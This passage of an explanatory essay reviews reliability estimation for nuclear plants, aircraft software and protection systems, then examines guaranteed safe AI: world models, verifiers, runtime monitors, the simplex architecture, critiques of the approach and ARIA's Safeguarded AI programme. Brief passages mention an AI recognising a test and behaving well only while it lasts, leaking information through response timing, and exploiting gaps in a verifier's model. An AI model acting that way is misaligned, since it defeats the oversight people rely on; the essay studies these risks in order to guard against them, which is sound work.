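The manufacturers' figures are hundreds or thousands of times lower than any estimate in the table, so the disputes over counting make little difference to the gap. Raju calculates that, even on assumptions favourable to the industry, the record implies a probability of only 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true frequency is 10⁻⁷ or less. His conclusion holds when he allows safety to improve exponentially over time or to vary between regions.

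Siu and colleagues object to the basic method of dividing accidents by reactor-years because it treats all reactors as interchangeable, although they differ in design, location and regulation, and operators have changed them after each major accident. Whole plants are too different to pool, unlike components such as pumps. Recently calculated accident frequencies for 61 American reactors range from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, averaging about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Those for new designs range from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

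This objection weakens Raju's most extreme result. None of his eight accidents happened in an EPR or an AP1000, so they show that older reactors did not have an accident frequency of 10⁻⁷, but the manufacturers had not calculated that figure for older reactors. Confirming the AP1000's figure from experience with 95 per cent confidence, however, would take about 6 million reactor-years without an accident, or 15,000 years with four hundred such reactors. The claim of a great improvement therefore rests on the calculations, and Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign, depending on the data used, that the industry had learned from past accidents.

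The formula for doubtful analyses offers a compromise. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that the AP1000 analysis has missed something important, and that the reactor would then be no safer than older ones, at about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year. (The one in 100 is invented.) The estimate becomes

0.99 × 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 3 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁶

or seven times the manufacturer's figure. The accident record supplies a rough value for P(X given not-A), which the collider debate lacked. The published uncertainty ranges do not make this correction. Siu and colleagues note that they typically cover errors in a model's numbers, but not errors in the model itself or accidents outside its scope.

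### Failures with a common cause

In 1966 General Electric estimated that its reactors had a one in a million chance per year of a catastrophic failure. According to the reasoning Raju quotes, each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years, so the probability of all three failing was 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in a hundred of each subsystem's failures has a cause that disables all three, the probability is at least 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

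When one event disables several components at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Treating the components' failures as independent is the same error as treating lost messages in a home network as independent. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each generator fails with probability 0.1 in a given year, independently of the others, the probability that 12 fail together is about 10⁻¹¹. Suppose instead that such a wave arrives once in a thousand years. The probability of losing 12 generators is then at least 0.001, which is a hundred million times higher. Each generator's own failure probability rises only from 0.1 to 0.1009, a change too small to notice in maintenance records for single generators.

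Analysts can add a shared cause to the model once they have thought of it. Westinghouse's figure, for instance, includes floods, high winds and earthquakes. The result then depends on how often they expect a flood high enough to overwhelm the plant, and Raju points out that knowledge of such extreme events is crude.

### A component that may be perfect

A reactor's protection system often has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. If each fails one in every 1,000 times it is needed, the chance that both fail together is higher than the one in a million obtained by multiplying the two rates. Some situations are harder to handle than others, and when the first channel fails, the second is more likely than average to fail too.

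*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a safe way to multiply probabilities for a system's two channels. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in England. The plant's main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a plausible claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor might believe it is probably perfect, meaning that it will never fail dangerously however long it runs.

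Write p for the probability that the complex channel fails when needed, and q for the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Both channels can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = p · q

The inequality allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The equality holds because imperfection is a fixed property of the design, so if p is known, learning that the simple channel has a fault does not change the chance that the complex channel fails on a given occasion. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the chance that the system fails on a given occasion is at most 1 in 100,000.

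The formula for doubtful analyses applies here too, with A now standing for "the simple channel is perfect". The probability of failure given A is zero, the probability of not-A is q, and the probability of failure given not-A is at most p. Engineers can estimate p by realistic testing, down to about one in 10,000. They have to judge q from proofs, reviews and tests that found no faults, and Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible.

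A correct proof does not make q zero, because the specification may be wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the one rated healthier, which could no longer send commands. A separate computer could detect low fuel, but the warning system used its signal only if both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the emergency to requirements based on a mistaken idea of what made a control computer healthy.

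The bound also assumes that p and q are known. An assessor is usually unsure of both, and her doubts may be linked. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that the engineers understood the requirements, in which case p is 0.0001 and q is 0.001. If they did not, p is 0.1 and the simple channel is certain to be imperfect, so q is 1. Her average values are about 0.001 for p and 0.01 for q, the same as before, and their product is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the average of p · q is about 0.001, which is about 80 times higher. Nearly all of that average comes from the case in which both channels share a misunderstanding.

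Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the probability of such a shared fault, and assume that the system always fails if there is one. The bound becomes approximately

P(system fails) ≤ C + p · q

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the lowest probability of common-cause failure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming. With the earlier values, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving p and q to 0.0001 each would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸ but leave the total at about 10⁻⁵.

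Another approach, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, makes no assumption about how the doubts are linked. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that p is below 0.0001, and 90 per cent sure that q is, can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The other 15 per cent covers every higher probability, including that of a system that always fails.

### Why testing cannot confirm one in a billion

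Aviation authorities require that the most dangerous failures of an aircraft system occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain this figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft, which accumulates about 10 million flight hours over its lifetime. If there are 100 ways in which a system failure could destroy an aircraft, each must have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for no such failure to be expected in that time.

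Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long it would take to check by testing that a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but a single failure would provide little information about the true rate.

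Debugging does not solve this problem. In an earlier experiment, programmers had repeatedly tested a program and fixed each fault they found. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that the program would need about 17 fixes to reach the required reliability. Finding the last fault alone would take 42 years, even if the program received only one input a minute in normal use and tests ran a thousand times faster than that.

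Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail together is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

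Such experiments can refute independence for fairly unreliable programs, but they can't confirm it for very reliable ones. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in 10 million. After 100 years of testing, there is a 92 per cent chance that nobody has seen them fail together. Butler and Finelli concluded that for such systems, people have to use extrapolation or non-experimental arguments to choose between redundancy and formal verification.

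A claim of possible perfection is an argument of this kind, and it greatly reduces the experience needed. Suppose an assessor starts with a probability q that a program is imperfect, and the program then runs for t hours without failing. If it has a failure rate r, the chance that it would have survived this long is e^(−rt). Whatever the value of r, the product r · e^(−rt) is never more than 1/(e · t), where e is about 2.718. It follows that

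P(failure in the next hour) ≤ q / ((1 − q) · e · t)

With q = 0.01, 3.7 million hours without a failure bring this bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would reach that total in 15 months. Without the claim of perfection, an assessor would need about 3 billion failure-free hours for 95 per cent confidence, which would take the same fleet a thousand years. But if the assessor should have started with q = 0.5, the bound after 15 months is only 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the assessor could not tell from the fleet's failure-free record that q was wrong.

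## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs that depend on a model of the world

Regulators require strong evidence that aircraft and nuclear plants are safe, and some AI researchers want advanced AI systems to meet a standard at least as strict. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot meet that standard. Testers can miss dangerous behaviour, and an AI might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. They propose proving that the AI's actions are safe. This requires a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, which is much harder to build than a model of a generator or a braking car.

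### Three components and six levels

A world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves, relative to the world model, that an unacceptable outcome is impossible or sufficiently unlikely. The AI's outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them, so nobody has to understand how the AI works.

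In an invented example, an AI manages a town's electricity by proposing prices each hour for the next hour. All the power arrives over one line, which overheats if the load exceeds 100 megawatts. The world model predicts how demand will respond to the prices, and the specification limits the chance of an overload to one in a million per hour. If the verifier can't prove that the proposed prices meet this limit, the town keeps its ordinary tariff.

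The braking car in CARLA already had this structure, with a model of its detector and brakes, a requirement to stop in time, and a model checker. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to household robots, medical diagnosis and even stabilising the climate. They rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
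| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to specific models made by people |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written by AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
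| 5 | None; the specification is proved for every possible world |

The learned weather models would be at about Level 1, although they give the best forecasts on most measures, so the levels don't rank models by predictive accuracy. Level 5 uses no world model, so people can verify only how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that a translated program gives the same results as the original. They can't verify that a robot will not hurt anyone. A single system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it.

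### Leaving things open

A world model can represent uncertainty about its own accuracy in two ways. One is to assign credences to several models. Suppose the town's engineers give 90 per cent credence to a model in which the AI's prices cause an overload with probability 10⁻⁷, and 10 per cent to one in which the probability is 10⁻⁴. The weighted average is about 10⁻⁵, ten times the limit, so the verifier rejects the prices.

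The other option is to specify a set of possibilities without giving them probabilities, as interval models do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour. They doubt anyone can build a highly accurate model of people that is also easy to interpret, and point out that such a model would itself amount to a human-level AI. The town's model might therefore give only a range for demand, from 30 to 95 megawatts.

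*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original paper, calls a model of this type a sound overapproximation, which means it may be vague but not false. The modeller has to choose how vague to make it. A range of 0 to 200 megawatts would almost certainly contain the real demand, but with a range that wide the verifier could never approve anything.

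Such a range is harder to find for the human mind. One reader asked Ammann how anyone could soundly overapproximate human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate a person, and limiting how much the AI may communicate. Ammann's reply describes a way to limit communication. If the verifier also requires a proof that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But nobody knows how many bits are safe. The second reader also noted that an AI could leak information through how long it takes to answer, the same channel that undermines some privacy software.

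### The per-step bound

The simplest allowance for model error in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is in a footnote. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that somebody has proved that a policy satisfies the specification for n steps in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues say we should then believe that it will satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least

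(1 − ε)ⁿ

This bound has the same form as the coupling bound for home networks. If the proof allows a failure probability of δ, the bound falls to (1 − ε)ⁿ − δ.

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a million steps, the bound is about 0.37. An AI that makes one decision per second takes a million steps in less than 12 days. A bound of 0.99 over the same period requires an ε of about 10⁻⁸, and over a year it requires about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

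The bound is pessimistic because it counts every model error as a violation. If only one error in a thousand led to a violation, the probability of completing a million steps safely would be about 0.999. But to use that figure, an engineer has to know how likely a model error is to cause a violation, and the corresponding probability was also the hardest number to estimate for the collider.

The formula requires that whenever the model has been right so far, its chance of being wrong at the next step is at most ε. Knowing only that the chance of error at each step, averaged over all possible runs, is 10⁻⁶ does not establish this. In the worst case, every run of a million steps contains exactly one error, at a different step in each run, and the guaranteed probability drops to zero. If the errors instead come in bursts of a thousand steps, about 99.9 per cent of runs contain none. Bursts help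 here, unlike in home networks, because a single error is enough to break the guarantee.

The footnote does not explain how to determine ε. Testing is as slow as it was for rare address collisions. At one step per second, showing with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at most 10⁻⁸ takes nine and a half years without an error. The testers also have to notice an error when it occurs. This is easy if the model gives a range and the observation falls outside it. If the model gives probabilities, a single observation rarely shows that it is wrong, just as a single flip could not refute the fair-coin model.

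Experts could instead estimate ε by auditing the model, but their doubts will mostly be about the model as a whole. As with the reactor calculations, a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important limits how confident anyone can be, however small its other errors are.

### When the AI changes its surroundings

Any estimate of ε from past data assumes that the future will be similar. Dalrymple and colleagues warn against this assumption because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. They give the example of a driverless car that has covered a million miles safely. If other drivers learn to expect caution from such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, that safety record no longer applies.

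The town's AI could cause a similar change. Suppose 10,000 residents own electric cars, each of which draws 7 kilowatts while charging. They have always plugged in at different times, so on a typical night about a tenth of the cars are charging at once and total demand is 47 megawatts. Then the AI announces very cheap electricity from 2 a.m., and everyone sets a timer. At 2 a.m. the cars draw 70 megawatts and the rest of the town draws 40, and the total of 110 megawatts overloads the line. In years of records, demand would never have exceeded 95 megawatts, because nobody had given the car owners a reason to charge at the same time.

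Even if nobody's behaviour changes, an AI that searches for the best plan will tend to find the model's mistakes. Suppose it can choose among 10,000 price schedules, and the model overlooks an overload in ten of them. A schedule picked at random has a one in 1,000 chance of being one of the ten. But these ten may also look the cheapest, because the model leaves out the cost of the damage. An AI that picks the cheapest schedule is then certain to pick one of them. Unlike the attacker on a private database, who had to look for gaps in the arithmetic, the AI can find the model's gaps without looking for them. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a version of this problem for safety specifications, which they call Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. The same reasoning applies to world models.

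A cautious model would prevent both accidents, but someone would first have to think of the possibility that all 10,000 cars charge at once whenever prices fall. If the model allowed for this, the verifier would reject the dangerous schedules.

### Learning when the truth is not on the list

Since people can't write down a model of everything, Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to build much of the model. They note that many learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in new situations, and that Bayesian learning solves this in theory. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of candidate theories and a degree of belief in each, called the prior. After each observation, it multiplies its belief in each theory by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The updated beliefs are called the posterior.

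If the true theory is on the list, the learner will normally find it. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens otherwise. For repeated independent observations, and under some technical conditions, belief settles on the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If P is the true distribution and Q a candidate, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

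where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. This is the relative entropy mentioned in the section on home networks. It is zero if Q is correct, and otherwise measures how fast the evidence for P over Q builds up on average.

The candidate with the smallest divergence can still be badly wrong about a safety question. Suppose that each hour the town's power line is cool, warm or overheated, with the probabilities below. The probability of overheating is unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. The learner has two candidates, A and B, and both are wrong.

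| | Cool | Warm | Overheated | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.2999 | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.083 |

Model B gives the correct probability of overheating, while model A gives one that is a hundred times too low. In a typical 100 hours the line overheats once, which multiplies the odds in favour of B by 100. Each of the 29 warm hours also favours B, by a factor of 1.63. But each of the 70 cool hours favours A by a factor of 1.4, and together they outweigh the other 30. The odds are about 111 to 1 for A after 100 hours, and about 3 × 10²⁰ to 1 after 1,000 hours. The learner is then practically certain of A, although A is wrong about how often the line overheats, which is the only information the verifier needs.

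A learner can become just as certain when neither candidate is better than the other. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two candidates, one that lands heads a quarter of the time and one that lands heads three quarters of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the second candidate, and each tail triples them in favour of the first. After 10,000 flips, 100 more heads than tails is unremarkable, but it gives odds of 3¹⁰⁰ to 1 for the second candidate. Later, a surplus of tails may make the learner equally sure of the first. So a distribution over models does not necessarily express how much the modeller ought to doubt them.

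Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, and several colleagues used Bayesian learning as a safety check in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their oracle estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. To be cautious, it looks for the theory that predicts the most harm among those still plausible, rather than relying on the most credible theory alone.

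A simple version of their argument runs as follows. If the true theory P is on the list, the odds against it don't grow on average, whatever rival Q it faces. An observation x multiplies those odds by Q(x)/P(x), and the average of this ratio over what really happens is

Σ P(x) · Q(x)/P(x) = Σ Q(x) ≤ 1

It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the true theory's prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.01, the oracle can check every theory whose posterior is at least 0.0001. There are at most 10,000 of these, since posteriors add up to 1. With 99 per cent confidence, the true theory is always among them, so the actual risk is no higher than the highest the oracle finds.

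The argument fails if the true theory is missing from the list, so Bengio and his co-authors have to assume it is there. In the power line example, B's posterior after 1,000 hours is far below 0.0001. The oracle therefore uses only A and reports a hundredth of the true risk. If the true theory had been on the list with a prior of 0.01, its posterior would typically have exceeded A's after about 110 hours.

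No learner can evaluate every possible theory exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior. More computation would bring the approximation closer to the exact posterior, but in the power line example the exact posterior is itself wrong. Their Level 2 test, which checks whether a learned generator gives enough weight to existing scientific models, would reveal the omission of a theory that scientists already have, but not of a cause that nobody has thought of.

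### Monitoring the assumptions

Because the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to compare the model's predictions with what happens while the AI is operating. If the two disagree, a simpler backup system would take over. Switching the AI off is not always enough, since a self-driving car at speed still needs something to steer it to a safe stop.

Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a cautious baseline controller. The verifier only has to prove that the advanced controller will keep the system where the baseline controller can still rescue it for the next few steps, not that the advanced controller is safe forever. If the verifier predicts that the baseline controller could no longer rescue the system after two more steps, the baseline controller takes over after one.

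Short horizons make the proofs easier, but they don't reduce the total risk from model error. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and one step per second, the per-step bound for one hour is 0.996, but after 278 such hours, or about a million steps, the combined bound is 0.37 again. The improvement has to come from the monitor. If it catches 99 per cent of the model's errors in time for the backup to act, the effective ε falls to 10⁻⁸ and the million-step bound rises to 0.99.

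A monitor can do this only if it can detect that an assumption has failed before the damage is done. If the town's demand slowly climbs past 95 megawatts, the monitor detects this with five megawatts to spare. But if 10,000 chargers switch on at the same moment, the line overloads as soon as the assumption fails. A monitor that checks only how often the line overheats is worse, because it gets no evidence against model A until the line has overheated. A monitor that checked only the generator's overall share of wrecks would never detect the weak battery.

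Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what to monitor. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, considers an autonomous vehicle that its developers validated for a certain range of visibility. The vehicle must detect when visibility has worsened and work out what this means for safe driving. Zou argues that models trained for prediction usually don't contain this information. They may capture the correlation between fog and collisions without representing which safety claims depend on clear air.

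Ammann gives a robotics example in which the link is simpler. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody has proved a bound on the error of this approximation, but a monitor could compare each bounce with the prediction and switch to a backup controller if the two diverged.

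### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes, objects that any proof will concern only a "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain" representation of the world. His main example is the Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers proved that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but proved nothing about the landing, or even about whether a transistor would fail. He also argues that modeling the physical world would require far more data about its starting state than anyone can collect.

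Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a developer who verifies an AI against a world model then has to convince everyone that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and examining each one.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that only precise predictions require complete starting data. For example, showing that electricity demand will stay below 95 megawatts doesn't require knowing what each resident is doing. The two sides mostly disagree about whether people can build models that are vague enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that people can build such models "risible".

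DNA synthesis has become the test case. An earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is safe for humans, and said it would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered, in another comment on Ammann's post, that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. I find this convincing, but it works by taking biology out of the proof and leaving the board to judge whether the listed sequences are harmless.

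Ammann defends a more ambitious version, in which a verifier would check every protein of a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect people. The method is cautious enough that it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a poison could pass the check and still be dangerous. The proof would therefore support a narrower statement than "this DNA is safe".

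The original paper anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of its replies is that an AI must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. An AI could succeed with a model that is accurate for a single plan, but a guarantee needs one that is accurate for every plan the verifier might approve. The AI's model might also be impossible for people to audit.

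Another reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The first point is true but doesn't favour any particular method. Making the beliefs explicit is a real but limited advantage. If the designers of the early-warning station at Thule had written down that any large radar echo from beyond the horizon must come from missiles, an astronomer reading the list might have pointed out that the moon also reflects radar. But people can write down only the assumptions they know they are making, and a long formal model contains many that its authors never notice.

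Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AIs will find and exploit every weakness in it. If he is right, proofs are necessary against such AIs. They may still not be sufficient, since an AI that can find every weakness in a system can presumably also find the weaknesses in the world model a proof depends on.

Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates defend the method's feasibility for closed, well-understood domains but describe its importance as if it were the answer to advanced AI in general. Hatfield-Dodds concedes that these are often different advocates. Ammann does set limits, saying that the approach suits power grids, supply chains and similar systems, but not chatbots, problems dominated by chaotic dynamics, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. These limits make the claims more credible,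 but they seem to exclude some of the original examples, such as robots that help people at home.

The two sides come closest on monitoring. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is true only of an unconditional guarantee. If the line is proved safe while demand stays below 95 megawatts, engineers have a good reason to measure demand.

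### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying gatekeeper.

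The programme has since changed direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview, Dalrymple explains why ARIA cancelled a planned strand of machine-learning research. General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills without special funding. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a revised programme thesis that Ammann wrote after becoming director, says the £18 million set aside for that strand went to software tools for modelling and proof. It adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

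Dickson predicted that AI would help with proving theorems much sooner than with modelling the world. The new thesis partly supports this. It says that fleets of AI agents will produce proofs on a scale people could not match, and that trust will then depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. AI assistants are supposed to help with this too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding its surprising consequences. But in the 2025 reply, Ammann opposed fully automating the modelling, because people would then be exposed to the AI's mistakes or to deliberate deception.

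According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has a budget of £59 million. Several of its theory projects have closed. Others are still active, including one led by Alessandro Abate on certifying AI agents and one led by Radu Calinescu on modelling and verifying systems that involve chance. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where there is already evidence that the method works. Engineers in HACMS, an American military research programme, built formally verified software, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles, among them a helicopter that carries people. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert teams. That work took a great deal of human labour, which AI might now replace. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections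 of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

Demonstrations on physical systems are at an earlier stage. The drones and the braking car described above met their guarantees only in simulation and with small models. The 2026 thesis lists energy networks, transport and medical devices as targets to attempt as the tools mature. For climate and other scientific models, it suggests checking consistency instead of correctness, much as Smith proposed for program proofs.

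Starting with software makes the world model much smaller. For a program, the model may consist of the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. This approach is close to Lee's advice to build machines that fit their models, but it still requires assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

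ARIA's current funding round is designed to look for gaps of this kind. The winning teams will build security products and have AI verify them, and a separate team with its own AI tools will then try to break in. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists the call at £20 million, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.
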